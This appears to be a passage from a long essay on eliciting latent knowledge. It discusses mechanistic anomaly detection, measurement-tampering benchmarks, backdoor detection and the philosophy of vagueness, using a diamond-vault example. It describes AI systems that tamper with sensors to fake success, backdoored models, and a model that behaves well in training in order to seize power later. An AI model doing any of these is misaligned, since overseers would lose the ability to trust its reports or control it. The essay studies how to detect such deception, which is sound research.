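The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 unanimous cases. One disagreement among them would raise it to about 1.6 in 10,000. The four VariErr annotators spent about 26 hours each on their first 500 items. At that pace, four annotators would need about 6,200 hours in total to label 30,000 cases, equivalent to three years of full-time work for one person, which a large developer can afford.

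The sample has to be random. If developers discard every disputed case, they learn nothing about how often observers disagree by finding that the rest are unanimous. The bound also applies only to cases like those in the sample, and the cases that come up when a system selects among many plans may be different.

For a bound of one in a billion, developers would need about three billion unanimous cases. This is three times the size of the training set they want to protect, and at the same pace it would take over 300,000 working years. Even a sample that large would bound only the rate of disagreement. If one case in a million contained a fake good enough to fool every observer, the three billion cases would include about 3,000 unanimous mistakes, and the developers would count them all as successes.

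Multiplying the judges' error rates can't justify one-in-a-billion confidence, because their errors aren't independent. If they were, five judges who were each wrong 1 percent of the time would all be wrong together only once in ten billion cases. But some fakes would fool everybody, which would keep the real rate at one in a million or higher. To show that the errors were independent enough, developers would need to know the truth in a huge number of cases without relying on the judges. That level of confidence therefore has to come from reasons to trust the judgment in a particular kind of case, such as a theft that the developers staged themselves.

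Labeling every example with extreme care would take too much work, so Christiano and colleagues suggest concentrating on the few labels that matter most. If a handful of examples lead training to favor the human simulator, they should have an unusually large influence on how the reporter answers in confusing situations. Developers could estimate each example's influence, then relabel the most harmful examples more carefully or discard them. To estimate that influence, they would need some situations in which they already know that the honest reporter and the human simulator give different answers.

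## Replacing a borderline question with a question about causes

The tests based on familiarity, checking and agreement are all meant to establish whether a question has an answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that overseers can leave many borderline questions unanswered by asking about causes instead. Overseers who can't decide whether this is the same chair they sat on a minute ago can ask why it looks the same. They have nothing to worry about if it has stood there undisturbed, but if someone worked to make it look the same, they will want to know, whether or not they would call it the same chair.

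### The usual story and its alternatives

The suggestion starts from what people would assume if they saw footage of a good future. They would assume that an AI had met people's needs and kept them safe, so that they went on living normal lives, and that working cameras had recorded them. Any part of this explanation could be false without changing the footage.

| What people assume | What might have happened instead |
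|---|---|
| The footage comes from the camera | Something else is supplying the footage |
| The camera's light detectors work | They have failed |
| The camera points at people | It points at a moving picture of people |
| The figures in front of it are people | They are automata built to look like people |
| The people look happy because they are | They are actors whom someone has trained to look happy |
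| The people's own brains control what they do | Tiny computers control some of their neurons |

In every alternative, someone has to do extra work to keep the footage normal. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their business only because someone chose it carefully. Neurons under outside control could produce much stranger behavior than a healthy brain does, so if a person still acts normally, an operator must be imitating normal behavior. This extra work makes the question about causes easier to answer than the question it replaces.

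The reporter has to distinguish the usual explanation from the alternatives, but it doesn't have to identify which alternative is true. Suppose a kidnapper replaces someone with a double, using technology that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues would accept the answer that the double resembles the person by chance. That answer should be enough to warn people that something is wrong, since nobody expects a stranger to look exactly like a friend by chance.

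### Four border cases

The table puts four of their examples into this form, with some of the questions reworded.

| Example | Borderline question | Replacement question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny machines in Bob's brain | Did Bob himself give this answer? | Did he give it for the reason people would suppose? | "Yes" if he picked 7 at random, "no" if he named Paris as the capital of France |
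| A replaced chair | Is it the same chair? | Does it look the same because nothing has happened to it? | "No" |
| Illness after a party | Was miasma present? | Did the guests fall ill for the reason that groups of people usually do? | "Yes" for flu, "no" for poison |
| A strawberry made from scratch | Is it really a strawberry? | Did it grow on a plant descended from ordinary strawberry plants? | "No" |

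Bob's two answers differ in that people can explain only the second, which they attribute to his memory. For the first answer, Christiano and colleagues treat unknown facts about the chemistry of the machines just like unknown facts about the chemistry of neurons. It remains open whether someone with machines in his neurons is still entirely himself. The machines could also steer many of the choices that people attribute to chance, without the reporter having to mention it.

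The chair has not simply stood there, whether somebody swaps in a duplicate or replaces the original one tiny piece at a time, though gradual replacement makes its identity harder to judge. In the ship of Theseus, a philosophers' example, people replace every part of a ship over many years. The ship looks the same for a more innocent reason, which is that the people repairing it choose parts that resemble the old ones. Whether it is the same ship remains open, and the researchers say they don't much care. Their method gives the overseers an explanation of the ship's appearance, but the overseers still have to decide whether that explanation worries them.

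The two answers about miasma differ because viruses cause most of the outbreaks that the overseers blame on bad air, while a poisoner only imitates the pattern. But if all the guests ate bad oysters, the overseers' theory may not determine whether this counts as miasma. The replacement question then has no clear answer either, because "the reason that groups of people usually do" is only as definite as that theory.

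The strawberry may require several questions. If an AI has put something on a plate that looks like a strawberry, people can ask where it came from and hope to hear that someone picked it from a plant. But "strawberry plant" is also unclear if the AI built the plant around the right DNA. They can then trace the plant back through seeds and parent plants until they reach one that is clearly a strawberry plant because it existed before the AI did anything unusual. A strawberry made from scratch has no such ancestry, and the reporter's best explanation may be that the atoms happened to come together. That doesn't settle whether the object is a strawberry. The method also doesn't help someone who asked for a strawberry made from scratch, because its history would be abnormal even if the AI did the job perfectly.

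### Cases C and D

In case C, a machine has ground the diamond to dust and put a false image on the camera. The overseers can ask whether the camera shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. The answer is "no" because the image is false, so they can reject the plan without deciding whether the dust is still "the diamond". If the machine had ground the diamond in plain view, the footage would show a heap of dust, with no normal-looking image to ask about. The overseers would again face the borderline question, although most owners would reject that plan on sight.

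In case D, a machine has replaced the diamond's atoms one by one, and the camera accurately shows the result. The overseers can ask whether the stone looks the same because nothing has happened to it. By the end of the process, the answer is clearly "no", and they don't need to decide whether the stone is still the original diamond. The answer is less clear earlier on. When the machine has replaced only one atom, the stone looks the same almost entirely because nothing has happened to the rest of it. The question about causes therefore has its own gray area, which comes sooner than the gray area for whether this is the same diamond. Overseers could remove it by counting any lost atom as a disturbance, but then polishing the stone would also count as one.

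The method also gives the right warning in A and B, where a fake or a false image accounts for what the overseers see. In E they see only a closed case, which looks the same whether or not the diamond is inside, so asking why it looks that way doesn't help.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

To use this idea on a working system, developers would need a procedure that finds the usual reason and detects when it doesn't apply. The Alignment Research Center designed mechanistic anomaly detection, introduced earlier, for this purpose. Developers would explain why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in trusted cases, where the diamond really is safe, and then flag any new safe-looking case that the explanation doesn't cover.

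The center wants an explanation of how the predictor's inputs and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce the forecast, without reference to anything else. Saying that training rewarded accuracy and that real diamonds stay where they are would be a different kind of explanation. In a very simple predictor, one neuron might represent "the diamond is in the room at minute 10" and another "the diamond is in the room at minute 11". A strong connection between the two would explain why the predictor expects diamonds to stay put.

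More formally, let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the predictor forecasts the pattern of interest for input *x*, and 0 otherwise. Let E[*f*] be the average of *f* over the trusted cases. For a new input *x*\*, the task is to work out how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms that explain why *f* varies among the trusted cases. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This kind looks for unusual processing, so it could pass a strange input that the predictor handles normally and flag an ordinary-looking one that it doesn't.

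One of the center's toy problems uses the Game of Life, described earlier. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart along a diagonal, and each reports whether a single cell is alive. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. In the trusted cases, whenever the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because a glider has traveled from one to the other. Suppose this pattern appears in 10 percent of the trusted cases, so that E[*f*] = 0.1. In a new case with the same pattern, *f*(*x*\*) = 1 and the difference is 0.9. The usual explanation accounts for all of this difference if one glider made the trip, but for none of it if two separate gliders happened to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

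The Alignment Research Center argues that the method could detect a theft even if the thief leaves an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond. Normally the atoms keep their arrangement because the forces between them resist small disturbances. A swap is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement survives it only because the thief built the replica to match. The center thinks "not stealing the diamond" could plausibly be defined as any action after which the diamond still appears on camera for the usual reason.

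### Tests on trained models

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four early datasets for detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI interferes with several measurements at once to make it look as if it has succeeded. One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a list called a vault starts out containing a Diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that may change the vault, and three measurements check its shine, its hardness and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints its contents. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, while other code has rigged the shine reading and the printed text, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

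The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. They had 5,000 trusted programs, simple enough that the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which a tenth involved successful tampering. They trained the detectors without using the true answers for the untrusted programs. Four techniques did better than simple baselines on this dataset. Results were weaker on a dataset of stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors. The best technique there treated disagreement among an example's measurements as a sign of tampering. It was still far from perfect, whereas a classifier trained on the true answers came very close. On a dataset of computer functions that could pass their tests and still be wrong, no technique clearly improved on the simplest methods.

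These datasets contain hidden facts but few unsettled questions. In the Python programs, the diamond counts as safe if the list contains any Diamond object at the end. This rule gives every program a definite answer and makes it irrelevant whether the object is the original.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested whether detectors can identify when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way. Johnston and colleagues modified the question sets of Mallen and colleagues, in which "Alice" answers correctly and "Bob" makes systematic mistakes, and fine-tuned their own models on them. They suspected that detectors tested on the original sets were partly responding to the name, since every trusted prompt said "Alice", so they gave each character type 16 names. They trained the detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-type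 names and tested them on prompts with names not used in that training. Detection became harder on most tasks, often much harder.

The best detector trained only on trusted data averaged an AUROC of about 0.85 across tasks for a Mistral model and 0.76 for a Llama model. Performance varied greatly by task. For the Llama model, the average over detectors was 0.93 on addition but 0.53, close to chance, on judging the sentiment of a text, even though the model had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on that task. Encouragingly for the causal approach, the detectors did about as well on questions where both characters would give the same answer as on those where their answers differed, so they did not depend on the model's output being wrong.

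Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results with a different method. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on a new input rises and falls, using the unmodified model's answer as the label. They do the same for a set of trusted examples. If the losses move together, the model probably relies on the same parts of its weights for both. They flag the new input if its loss moves independently of the losses on the trusted examples.

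The main tests of the method used backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. On an image benchmark with seven kinds of attack, the method's average defense rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, even when the models' makers had disguised the backdoor's effect on the models' activations.

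A backdoor may be easier to separate from normal behavior than a tampered camera. The attacker has added a second mechanism to the model, and Keenan and colleagues argue that it has to occupy parts of the weights that barely affect normal performance, or ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A predictor that simulates physics, however, could use the same weights to compute light reflecting off a diamond and off a fake. Only the simulated events would differ, so a comparison of weights might miss the difference. The researchers also have early evidence that their method detects images unlike those in the training data. This is useful against attacks, but in the vault it could cause false alarms about honest plans that are new.

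### How finely to describe a reason

A method that flags unusual reasons needs a way to decide when two events happen for the same reason. The Alignment Research Center proposed a rule for a simplified setting in which every safe-looking case has exactly one reason from a fixed list. Reason *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the safe-looking cases in the training data. Developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe the bad ones together account for at most a small share *ε* of these cases. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of them. A new case passes only if every plausibly good set includes its reason.

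If we leave out only reason *k*, the remaining reasons cover 1 − *p*ₖ of the cases, so they form a plausibly good set whenever *p*ₖ ≤ *ε*. The rule therefore flags every case whose reason had a share of *ε* or less in the training data. Suppose *ε* is 0.2 percent. The table divides the same events in three ways.

| How developers divide the reasons | Share of each reason | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
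| Nobody tried to steal the diamond; a defense stopped a thief; someone tampered with the camera | 90%; 9.9%; 0.1% | Tampering only |
| The same, with defenses split into 100 equally common kinds | 90%; 0.099% for each kind; 0.1% | Tampering and every defense |
| Nobody tried to steal the diamond; someone acted, and it still appeared on camera | 90%; 10% | Nothing |

Only the first division gives the result the overseers want. In the second, each kind of defense is as rare as tampering. In the third, tampering shares a category with the defenses, so both pass. Developers could improve the second by removing nearly all tampering from the training data. If tampering fell to 0.01 percent, they could lower *ε* to 0.05 percent, and all 100 defenses would pass. But a defense that never occurred in training has a share of zero, so the rule would flag it for any *ε*.

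Real explanations will not divide neatly into separate causes. The center notes that its rule also depends on limiting how developers can combine parts of an explanation. If developers can include or exclude individual cases at will, they can always construct a "plausibly good" reason that covers the new case, however suspicious that case is.

The center recognized in 2022 that a good detector might rate a clever new defense just as suspicious as tampering. It suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the latest event that affects both. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, or when a new defense stops the thief, that event is the diamond being safe on its plate. When a thief tampers with each sensor separately, the two readings share no cause after the decision to tamper. The detector could then pass the new defense and flag the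 tampering.

Two sensors may not be enough in case A. If the fake has the right appearance and weight, a single object on the plate causes both readings, as it did in training. The detector would have to distinguish "a diamond is on the plate" from "something that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the plate". The center expects richer relationships among real observations to help, and the jeweler's heat test could add one.

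A researcher who worked at the center until January 2025 imagined a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robots down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Nothing like this appears in the training data. He doubted that any description of the usual reason would cover this rescue but exclude tampering. He expected constant false alarms, even when a thief used a somewhat different drill, whereas colleagues thought only more outlandish events would cause them. He wasn't sure this was a real disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm close to working.

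He also examined a newer proposal, based on the idea that half-finished tampering can be detected. If we delete half the steps of an honest plan, a thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. A tampering plan shortened in the same way may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Overseers could use the predictor to test many shortened versions of a plan and reject the plan if any version produced conflicting camera images.

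He thought this was clever but saw several problems. A plan with 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ shortened versions, so developers would need an efficient way to search them. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and a plan without the hiring step would involve no tampering. An honest AI that protected every camera from a thief might also look guilty, because if half its steps were removed, the thief would succeed at half the cameras. He knew of no proposed solution to the last problem.

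He saw the same dilemma in the center's hope of catching a model that behaves well in training only so that it can seize power later. A narrow description of the model's usual reason for acting would produce false alarms in unfamiliar situations, but a broad one, such as "it does whatever helps it gain power in the long run", would cover both its good behavior and its betrayal.

He worried most about where explanations should stop. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains this further. If developers accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as another fact that needs no explanation, they leave unexplained what they most need to understand. One commenter replied that training already settles which facts a model memorizes and which it derives from others, so a well-designed search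 for explanations could follow the same division. Deception would then need an explanation, because the model derives it. The former researcher answered that the search would have to put effort into exposing deception even when this didn't help explain the model's performance, and he didn't see how to ensure that.

A researcher still at the center agreed that false alarms were among the most serious objections, but said Christiano still seemed to think they could be overcome. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic application could avoid the question of bare facts.

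The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a change of direction in 2025 toward the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs than one could by running it on random samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later personal account by one of the center's researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to this account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many people at the center remain optimistic. Developers therefore don't yet have a definition of "the usual reason" that they could build into a detector, although the phrase is clear enough to settle examples like the replaced chair.

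### Manipulation that leaves the usual story intact

Even a perfect detector of broken causal histories would miss some harm, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave subtle manipulation out of the narrow problem. They want a reporter to distinguish people who are safe for reasons nobody understands from people who are dead but still appear happy on camera, but they don't expect it to distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons nobody understands.

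For example, a virus might slightly alter how people behave and, over many years, completely change what they value. The people on camera would be real, the cameras would work, and nobody would be imitating anyone. The overseers might not be able to explain why people's values develop as they do, so a change caused by the virus would look like chance, just as Bob's choice of 7 did. The researchers would not even ask the reporter to mention idle machines in someone's brain that could make neurons fire at any time.

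The researchers would deal with manipulation separately. Manipulation is rare unless someone selects actions to bring it about, so they would compare the viewer of the paperclip advertisement with versions of the same person who saw other advertisements. To make that comparison, the AI would have to predict what would have happened if it or an adversary had acted differently. The researchers are unsure whether overseers could get such predictions from the AI, even if it answered every narrow question truthfully.

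## Defining clear cases without presupposing them

The tests based on familiarity, checking and agreement all relied on stipulations, such as reliable instruments or a full view of the vault. These stipulations helped the tests give the right verdicts, but some may have worked only by assuming in advance what a clear case is. Developers need a criterion they can apply before they know which cases are clear.

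### When "understanding" means being right

The simplest criterion is that a question has a clear answer if people would all give that answer once they understood the situation. In case A, a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. Suppose someone studies the stone for hours and still thinks it is real. We want to say that this person hasn't understood the situation. But if our only reason is that they got the answer wrong, then we are defining "understanding" as whatever makes people right. That makes the criterion circular, so it can't help us decide which cases are clear.

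In his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, the philosopher Crispin Wright finds the same choice in a familiar claim about color, that something is red if and only if normal observers would see it as red in normal circumstances. "Normal" could be statistical, meaning that the observers see as most people do and the circumstances are the usual ones. It could also mean that nothing is wrong with the observers' capacity to detect red and nothing in the circumstances interferes with it. On the second reading, the claim is true whatever color turns out to be, because any observer who got the color wrong would not count as normal.

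*Response-Dependence* (Yates, 2008) does the same with "square". We can be certain that square things look square to people who can identify shapes by sight, in conditions suited to judging shapes correctly, but we learn nothing about squares from this. If we instead specify good light, a plain view and statistically normal people, the claim has content. It may be true, but we can't know that just by thinking about the concept.

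### Wright's conditions

Wright calls a concept judgement-dependent if people's best judgements settle what it applies to, as opposed to merely tracking it. He tests a concept F with an equation of this form:

If conditions C hold, then *x* is F if and only if a suitable person judges that *x* is F.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains the four requirements that the equation has to meet.

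- **A priority:** anyone who has the concept can know that the equation is true by reflection alone.
- **Substantiality:** C describes the conditions in concrete terms, with no clause that amounts to "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
- **Independence:** C does not presuppose any facts about which things are F.
- **Extremality:** the best explanation for why the equation meets the other three requirements is that people's judgements settle what is F.

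Wright thinks red passes the test because one attentive look in good light is enough to judge it, and he describes good light as the light at noon on a cloudy summer's day, away from shadows. Shape fails because a person has to look from several positions to judge it, and the object must keep its shape in the meantime, so the conditions C presuppose facts about shape. Wright suggests having several people look at once. But anyone can still measure the sides and overrule the observers, and we know only from experience that visual judgments and measurements usually agree.

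"In the vault" behaves like a shape concept. The diamond has to stay put while people inspect the vault. Even if a whole panel inspects it at once, measurements and records can show that the panel is wrong, so the panel's agreement is evidence of where the diamond is but doesn't determine it. Narrow elicitation needs this, because a hidden fact must be able to differ from what people would conclude.

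Whether the phrase "in the vault" *clearly applies* to a diamond is more plausibly judgement-dependent, because it depends partly on how people use the phrase. We might therefore use the agreement test to define clarity but not location. But we would still have to describe the observers' conditions in substantial terms, as the table does for four phrases from the checking and agreement tests.

| Phrase | What it may assume | A substantial replacement | Where the replacement fails |
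|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors work as intended | They lead people to the right answer | Each image matches the light that reaches the lens | In case A, the camera shows an accurate image of a fake |
| The instruments are reliable | They will be right about this stone | They correctly identified 10,000 known stones | A thief can design a fake to pass them |
| The observers have a full view | They know every relevant fact | They can see into every container and know where each object has been | In case D, the stone has new atoms but has never moved, so they all answer "yes" |
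| The observers are competent | They apply the phrase correctly | They have spoken the language since childhood | They may share a false belief, as people did about miasma |

The agreement test did well on case D because its "full view" also included where each object's material came from. That was included because someone had already seen that it mattered to one of the five cases. If the question were whether the diamond still belonged to its owner, observers would need to see contracts as well. Choosing the facts for each question requires understanding the concept and perhaps what people care about. Specifying "all relevant facts" doesn't remove this requirement, because a fact is relevant only if it could affect the right answer.

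Wright finds the same difficulty in morality. To judge whether a remark was "culpably insensitive", a person must be morally suitable, and we can't say who is suitable without relying on moral facts. He has more success with intentions. People are usually right about what they intend unless they are deceiving themselves, and "no self-deception" is a whatever-it-takes clause. Wright drops the clause and presumes that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are, which makes the equation reasonable to believe but no longer certain. Developers could similarly presume that nobody has fooled the observers. This is sensible for a theft the developers staged themselves, but overseers can't presume it in deployment, because whether anyone has fooled the observers is what they want to find out.

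Two objections by the philosopher Mark Johnston, described in the lecture notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004), also apply to defining clarity by observers' agreement. First, we ordinarily say that John believes a thing is red because it is red. If being red consisted in people like John believing it, the thing's redness would no longer explain his belief. Similarly, we want to say that observers agree because a case is clear, but we can't if "clear" means only that they would agree. Second, Johnston points out that a belief needs content before it can settle anything, so the observers must understand "in the vault" before anyone polls them. This isn't a problem when the person using the definition shares the concept, but the definition can't supply the concept to a system that lacks it.

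### The blurred edge of "clear"

Even if we set these problems aside and let people use "clear" as they ordinarily would, the word is still vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of twilight, which covers the times on the border between day and night. People are just as unsure when twilight begins as they are when night does. So there are borderline cases of "borderline case", which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

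Someone could slide the diamond out through the vault door in steps of a tenth of a millimeter, starting a meter inside the door at position 0 and ending a meter outside it at position 20,000.

1. At position 0, it is clear that the diamond is in the vault.
2. For every *n*, if this is clear at position *n*, it is also clear at position *n* + 1.
3. Therefore, at position 20,000, it is clear that the diamond is in the vault.

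The conclusion is absurd, so the second premise must be false. In ordinary logic, there must then be some position where the diamond is clearly in the vault but would not be if it were a tenth of a millimeter further on. Nobody could say where that position is. If we add a gray zone of positions that are neither clear nor unclear, the same argument applies to the edge of the gray zone. Replacing "clear" with "clearly clear" gives the same result. The model of questions as partial functions leaves out this problem because it sorts every state into either clear or borderline.

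The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts that there is a sharp boundary and explains why we can't find it. The boundary of "in the vault" depends on how everybody uses the phrase, and usage could easily have been slightly different without anyone noticing. Someone who correctly answers "yes" right next to the boundary is lucky, because a tiny shift in usage would have made the same answer wrong. Knowledge can't depend on that kind of luck, so it requires a margin for error.

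Suppose the boundary is at position 10,000 and the margin is 5 millimeters, or 50 steps. People can then know that the diamond is in the vault only up to position 9,950. To know that they know it, they need a second margin, which takes them back to 9,900. If "clear" means "knowable", then it is clear *k* times over that the diamond is in the vault only up to position

10,000 − 50*k*.

At position 0, a meter inside the door, it is clear 200 times over but not 201 times.

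Bobzien (2015), in *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues instead that whatever is clear is clearly clear, and so on without end. On her account, a case is borderline when well-placed people can't tell whether the word applies. They then can't tell whether the case is borderline either, so there are no clear borderline cases. She allows that people also sort things into "yes", "no" and "borderline" for everyday purposes, and that a case can be clearly borderline in this looser sense. The diamond in the doorway is borderline in the looser sense.

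Bobzien's theory suits narrow elicitation because overseers need to recognize only the clear cases. If she is right, they can often do so even though they can never be certain a case is borderline in her stricter sense. Other philosophers think nobody is ever obliged to call a case borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Two competent overseers might therefore disagree about whether a case is clear without either being mistaken.

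People can also be wrong to think that a question is unsettled. We can find where a snake's tail begins by following its body down from the rib cage, even though "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question with no definite answer. A criterion based on whether a question *seems* unsettled would wrongly exclude this one.

### Cases that no definition foresaw

Definitions also fail in situations nobody thought of. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, called this open texture in the 1940s. He asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. "Gold" isn't vague in everyday use, and chemists can define it precisely, but no definition covers every way a substance might surprise us. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture.

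Suppose developers define "in the vault" so that it applies when every part of the diamond is at least a centimeter inside the walls. This settles the case of a diamond in the doorway. But suppose a machine makes the diamond vanish and reappear in the same place a thousand times a second. The developers never said whether the diamond is in the vault during the gaps, because they had no reason to think of this case. They could add a rule about gaps, but somebody could then invent a case that the new rule doesn't cover.

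Case D has a similar source. A stone normally keeps both its form and nearly all its atoms, so people have never had to decide which of these makes it the same stone. The Stanford entry makes the same point about John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. Past uses of "the same person" fit both "the same body" and "the same memories", because a person's memories had always stayed with their body.

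### Choosing a smaller set

One reply is to give up on finding the exact boundary. Developers can choose a smaller set of cases that lies well inside the clear region and that they can recognize. For the answer "yes", they might require that:

- a jeweler tested the diamond less than an hour ago, and a person then put it in the middle of the vault;
- the diamond is in one piece and at least a meter from every opening;
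- several people have watched it directly ever since;
- no machine in the vault has moved.

This list doesn't refer to clarity or ideal observers. The developers still have to judge that the cases meeting it are clear, but they can do this with their ordinary grasp of the concept. They also don't have to change the concept, as they would by ruling that a diamond is in the vault whenever more than half of it is inside the door. The list doesn't cover a diamond 99 centimeters from the door, though that diamond is just as clearly in the vault.

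Vagueness does little damage here. If the developers' measurements are off by a centimeter, they may count a diamond 99 centimeters from the door as a clear case, which is harmless. On Williamson's theory, it is clear that a diamond deep inside the vault is inside, clear that this is clear, and so on for as many levels as any practical purpose requires. On Bobzien's theory, this holds at every level.

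Open texture is harder to rule out. The flickering diamond could meet every condition on the list, because people can't see anything that happens a thousand times a second, so the list is not sufficient in every conceivable world. Developers might want to add that nothing weird has happened, as Christiano did in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's announcement. He thought people could sometimes say unambiguously that what they usually mean by "the diamond is sitting there and nothing weird happened to it" had happened. But if "weird" covers anything that would make the question unclear, adding this clause makes the definition circular again. It is safer to apply the list only to events that the developers have staged, because they would then need to be right about several thousand real situations rather than every possible one.

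This works well for choosing training data, and it is close to how Christiano and colleagues use the easy set. It helps much less in deployment. A plan that runs complicated machinery for ten years fails the last condition on its first day, whether or not the diamond is safe. The overseers then know only that the case lies outside the smaller set, as do most of the clear cases they need answers about.

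### Waiting for the plain failures to run out

Christiano replied that researchers did not yet need a precise definition. In the comments, he wrote that he felt much better about using the Alignment Research Center's definitions to judge a counterexample than about trying to state them formally. It would be important to firm up the concepts if every counterexample involved a borderline case, but in 2021 it was easy to find cases where algorithms failed unambiguously.

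This is a good reply to someone who wants to dismiss those failures, since a single plain failure refutes a training method whatever theory of vagueness is correct. But to show that a method *succeeds*, researchers would have to show that it gives the right answer in every clear case where the model knows it, so they would have to say which cases are clear. If the method gets a case near the doorway wrong, that might be a failure, or the case might fall outside the problem. The reply also doesn't help overseers who have to decide today whether to rely on an answer.

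Christiano himself raised two doubts about it. Precise definitions might be very useful for *finding* a solution even if nobody needs them to reject the existing ones, and the counterexamples might be flawed in ways researchers hadn't noticed. The second doubt seems less serious for simple thefts than for the stranger examples. The first is stronger, because researchers can't use their sense of what is obvious in a training method until they turn it into data, a scoring rule or some feature of the model.

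### Concepts that different models must share

The structure of the world might set the boundaries of some concepts, so that nobody has to write them down. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn words from only a few examples, which suggests that they do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can guarantee that another agent's model contains the first agent's concepts, even if the two models have very different internal parts.

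Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains *X*₁ and *X*₂ with hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from either observable alone, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

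In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, we can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk. Once we know the temperature, we can learn nothing about one chunk from the detailed state of a distant one. A die's bias similarly mediates between rolls, but it is not redundant, because we can't work it out from a single roll.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use to explain the same observables, provided Bob's latent also meets the mediation condition. They also prove the converse. If Alice's latent meets the mediation condition and is a function of every latent Bob could use that also meets it, then Alice's latent is natural.

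A small example has two photographs of the pedestal, one taken from the left and one from the right. Each has its own random specks, and nobody tampers with anything. Alice's latent is whether the diamond is there. It is natural because anyone can read it from either photograph and, once we know it, we can learn nothing about one photograph from the specks in the other. Bob describes the room in terms of atoms and has no word for diamonds.

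Suppose Bob's latent could take a value that left a 30 percent chance that the diamond was gone. The two photographs are independent given his latent, so one would show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent. But this never happens. Every value of Bob's latent must therefore determine whether the diamond is there, so Alice's concept is a function of his latent. Conversely, Bob could use either photograph as his latent, so Alice has her guarantee only if she can read her latent from each one.

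These conditions meet Wright's demand for substance, since they mention only probabilities and observations. They may also indicate where a concept stops applying. Wentworth and Lorell describe Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two batches will almost certainly give the same result if the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but they will disagree about half the time if it is fair. "Mostly lands heads" is therefore close to a natural latent for most coins but not for nearly fair ones, which are also the concept's borderline cases.

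However, natural latents don't always exist, and the useful ones are usually approximate. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the observables and to agree on how to divide them up. An AI's predictions are normally far better than a person's, so the theorem would apply only to observations on which the two already agree.

Fakes are a harder problem. Suppose a thief leaves a perfect fake in one case in 1,000. The two photographs still always agree, but only about whether something that looks like a diamond is there. That latent is exactly natural, while the presence of a real diamond is only approximately natural. When a photograph shows a diamond, the remaining uncertainty about whether it is real is only about 0.011 bits, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their result still holds approximately under small errors of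 this kind, but the approximate version limits only the average uncertainty. A translation could meet that limit and still be wrong about every fake. A third observation, such as a jeweler's heat test, would help with fakes that fail it.

In the 2021 comments, Charlie Steiner doubted that the sameness of a diamond is "out there in the diamond", since it depends on how people model the world. Case D supports him, because if the replacement stone gives the same reading as the original on every observation that people and the AI share, no latent they can infer from any one of those readings will distinguish the two.

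### A translator that always agrees with its teacher

Labeled answers may not settle which concept a word refers to when structure doesn't. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as filling in the human's variables with what the human *should* believe, and the human simulator as filling them in with what the human *would* believe. "Should" presupposes that there is a correct way to match human words to parts of the predictor. A contributor to an alignment forum, approaching the problem as a logician, argued that training on a teacher's answers does not select that matching, even if every translator it produces is honest.

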